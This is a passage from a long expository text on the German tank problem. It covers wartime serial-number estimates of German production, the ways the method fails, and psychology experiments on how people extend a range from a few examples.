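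Minka concludes that orthodox statisticians move from one rule to another when the first fails, whereas Bayesian theory gives a single right answer to every well-posed problem. But a problem is well-posed in this sense only once someone has chosen a prior and a loss function. The four posterior means and medians in the table of estimates range from 71.4 to 90 for the same tanks. Frequentists, for their part, don't have to use an unbiased estimator. They can prefer the best multiple of m, which has a smaller mean squared error than the unbiased estimator for every θ.

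Frequentists mainly reply that their methods come with guarantees. The statistician Larry Wasserman writes in *Comment on article by Gelman* (2008) that "Frequentist methods have coverage guarantees; Bayesian methods don't." The confidence bound for the tanks has this guarantee without a prior, but it still needs uniform sampling and a known plan for when to stop. Wasserman does accept some Bayesian methods, and he argues in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective* (2006) that a Bayesian procedure is objective if it has good frequentist properties. The 1/θ prior meets this standard for upper bounds.

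Coverage alone can also mislead. In an example from Rohde, observations are uniform between θ − ½ and θ + ½, and the smallest and largest of five are 0.01 and 0.99. The interval between them is a valid 93.75 per cent confidence interval for θ. Yet θ must lie between 0.49 and 0.51, since no observation can be more than ½ away from it. The usual frequentist remedy is to calculate the coverage only over samples with the same range, because the range shows how informative the sample is. The four-tank example needs no such correction, because for a given n, m contains all the information about θ.

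Martin (2025), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, asks what a posterior probability means when the prior does not express anyone's beliefs. He would accept it as a guide to belief if the posterior rarely gave high probability to false hypotheses, but he cites a theorem that no posterior from a default prior achieves this for every hypothesis. Suppose, for example, that θ is 80. The posterior under the 1/θ prior gives a probability of at least 90 per cent to the false statement that θ lies outside 79 to 81, whichever four tanks the army captures. A Bayesian can answer that any guess as narrow as 79 to 81 deserves a low probability after four captures. The problem does not arise for the general's question, whether θ exceeds a given number. Whatever θ is, the posterior gives a false answer to that question a probability of 95 per cent or more in at most 5 per cent of samples.

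## Serial numbers in the Second World War, and when the method fails

The standard estimate of a fleet's size requires serial numbers that run unbroken from 1 and a random sample of them. The Allied analysts who studied German equipment rarely had either. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how the analysts worked around this and compare the analysts' estimates with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry, which became available after the war.

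### How the analysts worked

The Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began the work in early 1943. Until then, the Allies had estimated German production by extrapolating from pre-war figures or working out how much equipment the German army would need. Reports from spies and prisoners contradicted one another so much that an analyst could find support for almost any figure. But German equipment carried makers' names, dates and serial numbers, which helped the Germans trace faulty goods and manage spare parts.

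The analysts started with tyres. British experts had collected markings from about 2,000 of them, found on aircraft shot down over Britain and in captured supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre had a serial number and a two-letter code for its month and year. Dunlop, for example, used the letters of "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards for the twelve months. Once the analysts could date the tyres, they could work out a factory's monthly output from how much its serial numbers had increased.

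For tanks, the analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers, many of them from captured log books, unit lists and repair records. Each type of tank had its own series of chassis numbers, and some central authority had allotted bands of each series to the manufacturers. Different models never shared a block of 100 numbers, so a change of model left the rest of a block unused. The analysts estimated how many numbers had gone unused and checked the resulting totals against tank engine production, which they estimated separately from engine serial numbers.

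Gearboxes were the most useful parts, because each type of tank used gearboxes from only one or two unbroken series of serial numbers. The analysts had no gaps to estimate, so the gearbox number from one fairly new tank could be as informative as a large sample of chassis numbers. They allowed for replacement gearboxes. By January 1945 they knew how many Panther tanks Germany had built in November 1944.

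Shortly before D-Day, the Allied armies wanted to know whether rumours of large-scale Panther tank production were true. The analysts had only two Panthers to examine, each with 48 rubber-tyred wheels. Each tyre carried the number of its mould. On one tank, all the tyres came from a plant with nine moulds, since every number from 1 to 9 appeared at least three times. The other tank had tyres from three companies. For one of these companies, the highest of about 20 mould numbers was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so the analysts estimated that the company had about 80 moulds.

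The standard formula, which also adds the average gap to the largest number, gives 79.85. Ruggles and Brodie estimated a 13 in 14 chance that any underestimate was smaller than 10 per cent. The confidence calculation gives about the same figure. If the company had owned 88 moulds, the largest of 20 numbers would have been 77 or less in (77/88)^20, or 6.9 per cent, of samples, which is about 1 in 14.

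British manufacturers then advised on how many wheels the moulds could produce, and the analysts subtracted an allowance for replacement wheels. As a second method, they used the ratio of moulds to tanks for three other types of tank. Both methods gave about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, and German records show 276. The error of 2 per cent was partly luck, because it is smaller than the uncertainty in the number of moulds alone.

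Ruggles and Brodie print no general formula, and the mould count is the only calculation they describe that follows m(1 + 1/n) − 1, the formula Clark and colleagues credit to the wartime statisticians. Most of the work consisted of breaking date codes, sorting numbers by maker, estimating gaps and checking one component against another. Leo Goodman published the general theory in 1952, and according to the blog post *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis*, he used Ruggles and Brodie's account as his motivation.

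### How accurate the estimates were

Ruggles and Brodie give monthly tank production for three dates.

| Month | Serial-number estimate | Intelligence estimate | German records | Error of serial-number estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | +39% |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | −10% |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | −4% |

The serial-number estimate is very good for August 1942, fairly good for June 1941 and poor for June 1940. All three are far better than the intelligence estimates, which were between 4.5 and 8.2 times the true figures. However, the two sets of estimates were not based on the same evidence. The intelligence figures come from a document of 10 August 1942, before the serial-number work began, so the serial-number estimates were made with hindsight.

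Ruggles and Brodie do not explain the error for June 1940. Sampling error is an unlikely cause. With correct numbering, the standard estimate from a sample of n tanks can exceed the true total by at most a proportion 1/n, so an excess of 39 per cent would require a sample of one or two tanks. The analysts could have overestimated the total by counting unused numbers as tanks, or by misdating tanks, since the chassis markings showed only the year of assembly.

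A popular version of the story makes the method look more precise than it was. Lee and Miller (2022), in *Generalizing the German Tank Problem*, repeat a claim that the statisticians estimated 256 tanks a month and intelligence estimated 1,400, when the true figure was 255. Other accounts give 246 for the statisticians' estimate and 245 for the true figure. The latter figures are probably averages of the three months in the table, which come to 246.7 for the serial-number estimates, 245 for the German records and 1,367 for intelligence. The averages are close because the overestimate of 47 tanks in June 1940 almost cancels the underestimates of 27 and 15 in the other two months.

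The results for other equipment varied more.

| Equipment | Estimate | German records | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 186,100 | −6% |
| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | about 79,800 | +22% |
| Half-tracks, 1941–44 | 48,900 | about 52,700 | −7% |
| V-2 rockets, to 15 September 1944 | at least 670 | 1,900 | −65% |
| V-2 rockets, 15 September to 29 October 1944 | 1,030 | 900 | +14% |
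| V-2 rockets, 29 October to 24 November 1944 | 700 | 600 | +17% |
| V-2 rockets, 24 November 1944 to 15 February 1945 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |

The German figure for tyres is an average for the whole of 1943. The figure for trucks may include only those built for the military, which would explain some of the apparent overestimate. Estimates from other intelligence methods were 900,000 to 1,200,000 tyres a month and about 200,000 trucks a year.

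Ruggles and Brodie plotted the estimates for seven types of equipment against the official figures, and every large error was an underestimate. The first V-2 estimate was too low because the Germans had used many experimental rockets in tests. These rockets had a separate series of numbers, and none landed in England or Belgium. Estimates of assault guns were 71 per cent too low for 1942 and 62 per cent too low for 1943, because the field teams had recorded no markings for many types. One collector was known for favouring Panther tanks. Separate estimates of gun production showed the true level, but the analysts did not adopt them.

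The analysts made a large error in the other direction for the V-1 flying bomb, which is not in the chart. Its assembly numbers were too complicated to use, so they counted components and estimated that Germany had built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000. The components existed, but a shortage of sheet metal had held up final assembly.

### An unknown first number

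If a series starts at a + 1 and the analyst assumes it starts at 1, the standard estimate is too high by a(1 + 1/n). For a taxi office that starts numbering at 1001, a is 1,000. A visitor who has seen four taxis, the highest numbered 1060, will estimate a fleet of 1,324 instead of 74. An analyst who knows a can subtract it from every number.

If a is unknown, the analyst can use Clark and colleagues' spread formula, which uses the difference between the smallest and largest numbers. They write that they had not found it elsewhere in print, but *Serial Number Analysis* (Caminati, 2023), a set of slides on Goodman's 1952 paper, attributes the same formula to Goodman.

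Not knowing the first number makes the estimate less precise. With n items seen, the variance is 2n/(n−1) times as large as when the first number is known, so it more than doubles for any sample size. With four tanks from a large fleet, the standard deviation rises from 20 per cent of the total to 33 per cent.

For Goodman's office furniture, where the smallest number seen was 83, the spread formula gives 2,883, two short of the true total. The estimate that assumes a start at 1 was nine short, although it is the more precise of the two, with a standard deviation of about 90 items compared with about 130 for the spread formula. Both estimates were closer than Goodman could have expected.

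### Gaps, blocks and separate factories

Unused numbers below the maximum also make the estimate too high. The analysts looked at the last two digits of the chassis numbers to find out how fully Germany had used its blocks of 100.

| Last two digits | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00–25 | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| 26–50 | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 51–75 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
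| 76–100 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

If Germany had filled every block, each quarter would contain about 25 per cent of the sample. Ruggles and Brodie do not print their correction, but a simple version assumes that the first quarter of every block was full. The 42 per cent of the Mark II sample in that quarter then represents 25 tanks per block, so the average block held 25/0.42, or about 60, tanks. Assuming full blocks would overestimate Mark II production by about two-thirds. For the Mark III, the same calculation gives 83 tanks per block and an overestimate of 20 per cent.

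Gaps between factories' serial numbers can be much larger. Suppose one factory has built tanks 1 to 40 and another has built tanks 1001 to 1040. An army captures tanks 12, 31, 1008 and 1027. Treating them as one series gives an estimate of 1,283 tanks, when there are only 80. If the army knows where each factory's numbers start, it can estimate 45.5 tanks for the first factory and 39.5 for the second, 85 in all.

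*The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) deals with this kind of numbering. When the starting numbers are unknown, the analyst can sort the captures by factory, apply the spread formula to each group and add the results. In the example, this gives 56 tanks for each factory, or 112 in total. This total is further from the truth because both ends of each range are estimated from only two captures. The formula gives no estimate for a factory with only one capture, because a single serial number has no spread. If the army captures nothing from a factory, the analyst may not know it exists, and the total will be too low. The missing assault guns and experimental rockets caused errors of this kind.

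### Unequal chances of capture

An army that captures mostly older tanks will tend to underestimate the enemy's fleet. Suppose the chance of capture falls linearly from the oldest tank to zero for the newest. With four captures, the standard estimate is then 26 per cent too low on average, or about 59 for a fleet of 80. The 95 per cent confidence bound falls below the true fleet size in 27 per cent of samples instead of 5 per cent.

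Capturing more tanks improves the estimate but makes the bound less reliable. With 100 captures, the 95 per cent bound is only 3 per cent above the largest number seen, because it is calculated as if the newest tanks were as easy to capture as the rest. Under the straight-line pattern, that bound is below the true total in 92 per cent of samples.

The bias can also go the other way. Simon imagines that older tanks are at fronts where they are harder to capture, so newer ones are overrepresented in the sample. The estimate will then tend to be too high. Because the largest number seen cannot exceed the total, the overestimate is at most 1/n of the total, a narrower limit than the one on underestimates.

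Aircraft tyres were 15 per cent of production but almost 60 per cent of the wartime analysts' sample, because so many of the sampled tyres came from aircraft shot down over Britain. The analysts corrected for this bias by treating aircraft and truck tyres separately. Each major manufacturer's share of the sample then matched its share of estimated production, which suggested that no other large bias remained.

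Tanks also take time to reach the front, so even a perfect estimate from captured tanks describes production weeks or months earlier. The dates on components helped the analysts measure this delay. If a tank captured in December 1944 had parts with inspection dates from June to October, its factory had probably assembled it in November.

In 1954 Goodman described a test for whether a sample of serial numbers is uniform. The analyst plots how many of the numbers lie below each value and compares the plot with a straight line from the smallest number to the largest. For a sample of 31, Goodman would reject uniform sampling if the greatest vertical distance reached 8/29 of the full height, or 0.28. About 2 per cent of uniform samples reach that distance. He found a distance of 0.16 for the office furniture.

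The test often misses serious bias. *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis* reports a simulation of 100 samples of 31 numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on 500, although the true total was 2,885. The average estimate was about 1,530, 47 per cent too low, yet only 33 of the samples failed the test. One reason is that the test compares the sample with a line that ends at the largest number seen, so it can't detect that the sampling has missed everything above that number.

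### Numbers scrambled on purpose

From 1940 the Germans replaced manufacturers' names on tanks with three-letter codes. The codes hid the makers poorly, because most firms kept their distinctive nameplates, and Krupp at Magdeburg filed off its name and stamped the code in its place. The serial numbers also stayed in order, so the Allies could still estimate the total.

Random serial numbers would have prevented this kind of estimate. Suppose an army gives its 80 tanks different numbers picked at random from 1 to 10,000. The largest of four captured numbers will average about 8,000, and the standard estimate will average about 10,000, which is the size of the range the army chose from rather than the size of its fleet. But the army then needs a list to match numbers to production dates, and can no longer recall a faulty batch by a range of numbers. Lee and Miller note that many companies now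 generate serial numbers with formulas that hide this information.

An observer who can't use the order of the numbers can still count repeats. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) gives a simple estimate based on the birthday problem, which asks how many people it takes for two to share a birthday. If the first repeat comes at observation T, the estimated total is T(T−1)/2. For example, if the 12th taxi a traveller sees is the first repeat, the estimated fleet is 66. With a million items, the first repeat takes about 1,250 observations on average, whereas an observer who can use the order needs only a few numbers for a rough estimate. The paper also develops methods for intermediate cases, where an observer can rank only some pairs of items.

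Counting repeats doesn't work for captured tanks, which never come up twice.

### Other statistics and more dimensions

Lee and Miller tried to improve on the standard formula, which uses the largest number, by using the second-largest, the third-largest and so on, and weighted averages of several of them. None of these estimators had a smaller variance than the standard formula, as the theory of unbiased estimators predicts.

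They also extended the problem to points in a plane. If n points fall at random in a square with one corner at the origin and sides of unknown length θ, their coordinates give 2n uniform values, and the estimate of θ is (2n+1)/(2n) times the largest coordinate. In L dimensions, Ln replaces 2n. For a circle with a known centre and unknown radius θ, the estimate is the same factor times the largest distance from the centre, because the probability that a point falls within a distance x of the centre is (x/θ)², the same as the probability that two uniform values are both below x. If the furthest of four points is 60 metres from the centre, the estimated radius is 67.5 metres.

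### Later uses

Simon lists many later applications, including estimates of the number of cases in a court, the size of a leak of diplomatic cables and how long a species existed. The true total often remains unknown in such cases, so Goodman's furniture and the wartime records are unusually good tests of the method.

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) applies the method to a flying robot that follows a smell to its source. Close to the source, the concentration hardly changes from place to place, so the robot cannot easily tell when it has arrived. An earlier version circled for several seconds, stirring up the air and draining its battery. France treats the concentration at the source as the unknown maximum, θ, and each sensor reading as a serial number between 0 and θ.

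The robot stores only the number of readings, n, and the highest so far, m. From these it calculates a 97.5 per cent upper bound for θ, m × 40^(1/n). When its navigation program calls for a landing, the robot lands only if the bound is at most 1.25 times the current reading. The current reading cannot exceed m, so the robot can't meet this condition until 40^(1/n) is at most 1.25, which takes 17 readings. After 20 readings the bound is 1.203m, and the robot may land if the current reading is at least 96 per cent of the highest.

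The flight tests used two kinds of chemical sensor, and some also used a camera. Every flight ended within a metre of the source, and average times ranged from 94 to 122 seconds. But every flight used the rule, so the results do not show how much it contributed.

Smells fit the assumptions less well than tanks do. Far from the source, most readings are weak or blank. Like capturing mostly old tanks, this makes the bound too low, and the robot may land too early. A slow sensor can also report the same puff of air several times. If 20 readings contain only as much information as five independent ones, the bound should be 2.09m instead of 1.203m. France recommends spacing the readings further apart than the sensor's response time. Spacing does not help if the robot is caught in a pocket of recirculating air, where it can satisfy the rule without sampling the stronger smell near the source.

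## How people extend a range beyond the examples they see

People often judge how far a range extends without using a formula. A doctor who knows the insulin levels of a few healthy patients has to decide how much higher or lower a level could be and still be healthy. This is the taxicab problem with both ends unknown. The doctor has only examples from inside the range, just as a traveller sees only the numbers of trams that exist.

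### The healthy-levels experiment

In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* (1998), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum reported how six people handled a problem of this kind. On each trial, several dots appeared on a blank computer screen whose two dimensions represented insulin and cholesterol levels. Tenenbaum told the subjects that the dots were random examples from a hidden rectangle of healthy levels, and asked them to mark the rectangle with the mouse as accurately as they could.

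He set the horizontal spread of the dots, from the leftmost to the rightmost, at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 units in a window 24 units wide. The vertical spread took the same six values, and the number of dots was 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 or 50. Each person saw every combination once, in random order, for a total of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 trials.

Before these, each person did 24 practice trials and saw the true rectangle after each guess. Tenenbaum thought this feedback was unlikely to have taught them a rule, because the true rectangles varied widely and rarely matched the best guess under any of the theories he was comparing.

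People drew their rectangles beyond the outermost dots. They went further when the dots were more widely spread, and less far when there were more dots. The extra distance also grew more slowly with spread when there were many dots. For each combination of spread and number of dots, Tenenbaum averaged 72 measurements across the six people and both directions.

### A model with both ends unknown

Murphy (2006) derives Tenenbaum's Bayesian model step by step in *Bayesian concept learning*. The one-dimensional case is enough here. Let r be the spread of the n examples and w the unknown width of the hidden range. The prior is proportional to 1/w and has no preferred location. The likelihood is 1/wⁿ for any range that covers all the examples, so each such range has weight 1/w^(n+1).

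A range of width w can slide a distance of w − r while still covering every example. All the ranges of that width together therefore have a weight of (w − r)/w^(n+1). Integrating this over every width from r upwards gives

1 / (n(n−1)·r^(n−1)).

Now consider a new point at a distance d beyond the nearest example. A range that contains this point as well must cover a spread of r + d, so the total weight of such ranges is the same expression with r + d in place of r. Dividing the second weight by the first gives the probability that the new point belongs to the range:

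(r / (r+d))^(n−1).

As before, two unknown ends require at least two examples.

Tenenbaum assumed that people draw the edge where this probability falls to one half. Solving for d gives

d = r(2^(1/(n−1)) − 1).

This edge is the posterior median for the end of the range. When the lower end is known to be zero, the median lies m(2^(1/n) − 1) beyond the largest value. The table gives both distances for each number of dots used in the experiment, along with the average gap between neighbouring examples, r/(n−1).

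| Dots (n) | Edge with both ends unknown, as a multiple of r | Average gap, as a multiple of r | Edge with one end unknown, as a multiple of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.500 | 0.260 |
| 4 | 0.260 | 0.333 | 0.189 |
| 6 | 0.149 | 0.200 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

With both ends unknown, three examples give the same multiple as two examples with one end known, because one example is in effect used to locate the other end. For the four tanks, the spread is 41, so the edge is 0.260 × 41 = 10.7 above the largest number. That puts it at 70.7, the median found earlier for a range with two unknown ends.

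In two dimensions, a healthy person must be within both ranges, so the model multiplies the two probabilities. For a point level with the dots but to one side of them, only the horizontal range matters, so the one-dimensional formula gives the position of the edge, where the probability is one half. At the corners of the rectangle formed by these edges, the probability is one half times one half, or 25 per cent. The region where the probability exceeds one half therefore has rounded corners, and Tenenbaum used the smallest rectangle that encloses it as the prediction.

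### How the rival models compare

The simplest alternative is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the tightest rectangle around the dots. The six people did not follow this rule, which gives d = 0 for every spread and number of dots.

Another rival, which Tenenbaum calls weak Bayes, ignores how the examples were chosen. It rules out any range that misses an example, but treats all the remaining ranges as equally good explanations of the data. The likelihood is then 1 instead of 1/wⁿ, and only the prior limits how far people should go. Tenenbaum used a prior that expects a typical size, with density proportional to e^(−w/σ), where σ is the average width. Under weak Bayes, the probability that a new point belongs is e^(−d/σ), which falls to one half at

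d = σ log 2

or about 0.69σ. Neither r nor n appears in this formula. Changing σ moves the predicted edge in or out by the same amount on every trial, so no value of σ can reproduce the pattern in the drawings.

The full Bayesian model, whose likelihood is 1/wⁿ, reproduces the general pattern under either prior. The choice of prior matters most when there are only two dots. The table shows the predicted distance of the edge for two dots, with σ set to 5 units in both models that use it.

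| Spread (r) | Weak Bayes | Bayes, scale-invariant prior | Bayes, expected-size prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.47 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 4.00 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 3.47 | 8.00 | 2.03 |

Under the scale-invariant prior, the distance from the outermost dot to the rectangle's edge doubles whenever the spread of the dots doubles. For two dots 8 units apart, the model adds 8 units at each end, which makes the rectangle 24 units wide, as wide as the whole window. Under the expected-size prior, the distance grows more and more slowly relative to the spread, and Tenenbaum found the same curve in people's drawings. With ten dots spanning 8 units, the edge is about 0.6 units beyond the outermost dot under either prior.

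Tenenbaum explains that the scale-invariant prior suits someone with no idea of the scale, whereas his subjects could see the size of the window. They could also have learned a typical size as they went along, since no set of dots in the main trials was more than 8 units across.

He reports that σ = 5 gives an excellent fit, but he gives no numerical measure of fit and no results for individual people. He also chose σ after seeing the same data. These limitations weaken the case for the expected-size prior more than the case for the Bayesian likelihood, because the scale-invariant version has no adjustable parameter and still predicts that d rises with r and falls with n.

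Changing the assumption about where people draw the edge would also change the predictions. If people stopped where the probability was 75 per cent, the scale-invariant prior for two dots would put the edge a third of the spread beyond the outermost dot, instead of the whole spread. But the distance would still be proportional to r, so a different threshold would not produce the curve.

A more serious problem is that a much simpler rule would give similar drawings. Someone could extend the range by one average gap at each end, without calculating a posterior, and would still go further when the dots are spread out and less far when there are many. The same rule underlies the unbiased estimate for tanks when the first serial number is unknown. It matches the scale-invariant model exactly for two dots and goes somewhat further than the model when there are more dots. Tenenbaum did not test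 it against the drawings. The experiment therefore shows that six people responded to the spread and number of dots roughly as the Bayesian model predicts, but not that they used Bayesian reasoning.

### The size principle

The likelihood of 1/wⁿ is an instance of the size principle. When examples are drawn at random from a set, each one raises the probability of smaller sets that contain all the examples relative to larger ones. This is why the four captured tanks were stronger evidence for a fleet of 80 than for one of 160.

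The principle also applies to sets that are not ranges. Suppose a computer uses a simple rule to pick a set of whole numbers up to 100, then shows you 16, 8, 2 and 64 as random members of the set. You will probably think of the powers of two, although all four numbers are also even. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but six powers of two, starting from 2. The probability of the four examples is 1/6⁴ if the set is the powers of two and 1/50⁴ if it is the even numbers, so Murphy puts the likelihood ratio at almost 5,000 to 1 in favor of the powers of two.

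The likelihood alone would favour an even smaller set, such as the powers of two except 32. People do not consider that a natural rule, and the model gives it a low prior probability. With rectangles, the model averages over the tightest one around the dots and slightly larger ones, so the boundary it estimates lies beyond the outermost dots.

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tried this game on eight people, who rated how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the set. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave ratings near 1 to powers of two and near 0 to everything else. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they treated the set as a range. Their ratings fell below one half about 2 or 3 below the smallest example and 2 or 3 above the largest, which is roughly the typical gap between neighbouring examples.

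These numbers have a spread of 7 and an average gap of 2.3. The scale-invariant model puts the edge 1.8 beyond the examples, and the ratings are too coarse to distinguish that distance from the average gap. In the thesis behind this work, *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, Tenenbaum (1999) accepts that people may use simple rules of thumb to approximate the Bayesian calculation in the number game.

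Across the entire number game, the Bayesian model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74 per cent, and one that always chose the smallest set accounted for 47 per cent. The Bayesian model had two adjustable parameters: the prior weight given to arithmetical rules relative to ranges, and the typical width of a range.

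People settle on a rule such as "powers of two" after four examples, but Tenenbaum reports that it took about 50 dots before their rectangles came close to the tightest one. A few examples are enough to dismiss the next natural candidate after the powers of two because that set is several times as large. For any rectangle, though, there is another that is only slightly larger, and each new dot barely helps people distinguish between the two.

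### Examples from inside the range and examples chosen independently

The size principle holds only if the examples are drawn from the set itself. Psychologists call this strong sampling. Under weak sampling, the items are chosen independently of the set, and the observer then learns whether each one belongs.

Suppose Newman's traveller never sees a tram, but picks the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60 himself and asks a clerk whether trams with those numbers exist. The clerk says yes each time. This proves that the town has at least 60 trams, but the traveller would get the same answers whether it had 60 or 6,000. The likelihood is 1 for every total from 60 upwards, so the posterior is the prior with the totals below 60 removed. If the traveller starts with the 1/N prior, he gets no usable posterior, however many times the clerk says yes. If the clerk says no to a number, the total must be below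 that number.

Weak Bayes is therefore the correct model for the traveller with the clerk, but it was wrong for the healthy-levels experiment because the instructions said that the dots were random examples from the rectangle. Outside the laboratory, people often have to guess how their examples arose. For instance, they may not know whether a doctor measured patients already known to be healthy or chose several insulin levels and checked whether people with those levels were well.

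In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012), Navarro, Dry and Lee studied what people assume about how examples were chosen when nobody tells them. They traced the two kinds of sampling to earlier theories. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard used a Bayesian argument based on weak sampling to explain how people and animals generalise from a single example to similar cases. In 2001 Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the theory to several examples and to sets that are not ranges, and made strong sampling central to it.

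Navarro and colleagues proposed a mixture of the two. Let the whole scale have length 1, and let q be the probability that an example comes from the hidden range. Each example then multiplies the weight of a range of width w by

(1 − q) + q/w

as long as the range contains it. Setting q to 1 gives strong sampling and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. An intermediate value makes sense when the examples may not be independent. Someone who tries four Australian beers, two of them the same brand, should not conclude from them that all beers have about 4.5 per cent alcohol. The four beers may contain only as much information as one or two independent ones, just as tanks lost in the same skirmish count for fewer than their number.

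To see the effect of q, suppose a learner thinks ten bands of latitude are equally likely to be the tropics, then hears that Singapore and Cairns are both tropical. Five of the bands contain both cities, and four of those five also contain Brisbane, which is actually about four degrees outside the tropics. Under weak sampling, the learner gives Brisbane an 80 per cent chance of being tropical. Under strong sampling, narrower bands get more weight and the chance falls to 75 per cent. With q at about a third, it is 77 per cent.

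### Differences between people

A single set of answers can't show which kind of sampling a person has assumed. Someone who stays close to the examples may be assuming strong sampling, or may have expected a narrow range from the start. Showing the person more examples within the same range can help separate these explanations, because the person should become more reluctant to go beyond the examples under strong sampling but should not change their answers under weak sampling.

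Navarro and colleagues showed people samples that grew in stages. In the first experiment, 22 undergraduates judged the temperatures at which a bacterium survives, the soil acidity that produces cream-coloured flowers and the hours at which a bandicoot forages. They saw three, then five, then ten examples for temperature and acidity, and one, then three, then five for foraging. At each stage they gave the probability that each of 24 other values belonged to the range, which made 216 judgements per person.

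The analysis found that when the sample grew but its outermost example on one side stayed the same, the average probability for values beyond that example fell by only 2.3 percentage points. By comparison, with the scale-invariant prior and full strong sampling, going from three examples to five lowers the probability at a distance of half the spread from 44 per cent to 20 per cent. The comparison is rough because the average includes distant values whose probabilities were probably already low, but the observed change is still small.

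The direction of the change is fairly certain. Of the 22 people tested, 17 changed in the predicted direction. If each person had been equally likely to go either way, 17 or more would have done so less than 1 per cent of the time. This is a more cautious check than the test Navarro and colleagues report, which finds a very high level of statistical significance but treats 1,408 pairs of answers from those 22 people as independent.

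People differed widely around these averages. Two people gave similar answers after seeing three temperatures, but their answers diverged as the sample grew. The best-fitting q was 0.02 for one and 0.47 for the other. For the foraging hours, at least two people had a q of 1. Most people were between the extremes and nearer to weak sampling, although the examples they saw all came from inside the range.

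The second experiment tested whether a story about the source of the examples would change q. Twenty people imagined they were exploring the tropics and judging, for instance, which fruits were good to eat. Eight read that a helpful local guide had supplied the examples, which implies strong sampling. The other twelve read that they had gathered the examples themselves, more or less at random. Ratings beyond the examples fell by the equivalent of 3.0 percentage points as the samples grew, but the story made no detectable difference to q. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and Navarro and colleagues suspect that the story was too subtle a hint.

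These results do not contradict Tenenbaum's. He told his subjects outright that the dots were random examples, and he varied their number from 2 to 50. Any q above zero eventually leads to the true range, so even a person with a low q will draw close to the examples if there are enough of them. But his smooth average curves may hide the same variety among individuals. He had only six subjects, so one or two who responded strongly to the number of dots could have produced much of the effect.

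### Learning words from a few examples

Researchers have tested the size principle most often with words. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives the example of a learner who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If the learner hears it applied to three more Dalmatians, all three meanings remain possible, but "Dalmatian" seems much more likely. If one dog in 20 were a Dalmatian, four dogs picked at random would all be Dalmatians only once in 160,000 times. Xu and Tenenbaum call this a suspicious coincidence, and they found that both adults and four-year-olds take account of it.

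Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) offered a different explanation, based on memory and attention. When three Dalmatians appear side by side, people can compare them and notice what they share, which makes the narrow meaning stand out. When the researchers showed the examples one at a time, the effect reversed, and people chose the broader meaning more often after three examples than after one.

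In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each to find out why the results differed. Participants saw one or three pictures with an invented name, such as three green peppers called "wugs", and picked out the other wugs from 24 pictures. Lewis and Frank measured, in standard deviations, how much less often people chose the broader category after three examples than after one.

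| Order of trials | Examples shown together | Examples shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One-example trials first | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Three-example trials first | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The order of the trials made a large difference, but showing the examples one at a time had no reliable effect overall. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three green peppers still had them in mind when they saw a single one, so they did not treat it as the only example. This would explain why Spencer and colleagues, whose three-example trials came first, found a reversal. It would also mean that the size principle still holds, but depends on how many examples people have in mind, which may be more than the number on the screen.

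While these experiments varied the number of examples, a separate study by Xu and Tenenbaum, also from 2007, varied who chose them. Every learner ended up with three examples from the same narrow category. In one group, a teacher who knew the word chose all three. In the other, the learners saw one example and picked the other two themselves, which is weak sampling. The model predicts that learners will infer a narrower meaning when the teacher chooses, and the results were consistent with this. The difference was 1.49 standard deviations among 14 adults and 1.21 among 24 children, but with so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the adults was wide, from 0.01 to 2.97.

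In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), Lewis and Frank repeated this study five times, four online and one in person. The first attempt recruited 294 adults and kept 195 for analysis, since many of the others had given answers that fitted neither a narrow nor a broad meaning. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.51, so it could have been zero. The teacher in this version appeared only as text on a screen, and Lewis and Frank added a picture in the next version to make the teacher more prominent. The five experiments combined did show that people generalise more narrowly from a teacher's examples, but the effect was much smaller than in the original study.

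A teacher also doesn't choose examples quite at random. The best way to convey a range of healthy levels with two examples would be to show its two ends. A learner who knew this would draw the smallest rectangle containing the two dots, whereas the random-sampling model extends the range at each end by the full spread of the examples.

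## How people predict totals from partial amounts

Guessing a film's final takings when it has made $40 million so far is the taxicab problem with one observation. The takings so far, m, lie somewhere between zero and the final total, which is the unknown maximum, θ. People make similar guesses about how long they will stay on hold or how long a politician will stay in office. Unlike Newman's traveller, they usually know something about similar cases, and psychologists have used their guesses to find out how much they know.

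### The best guess under three kinds of prior

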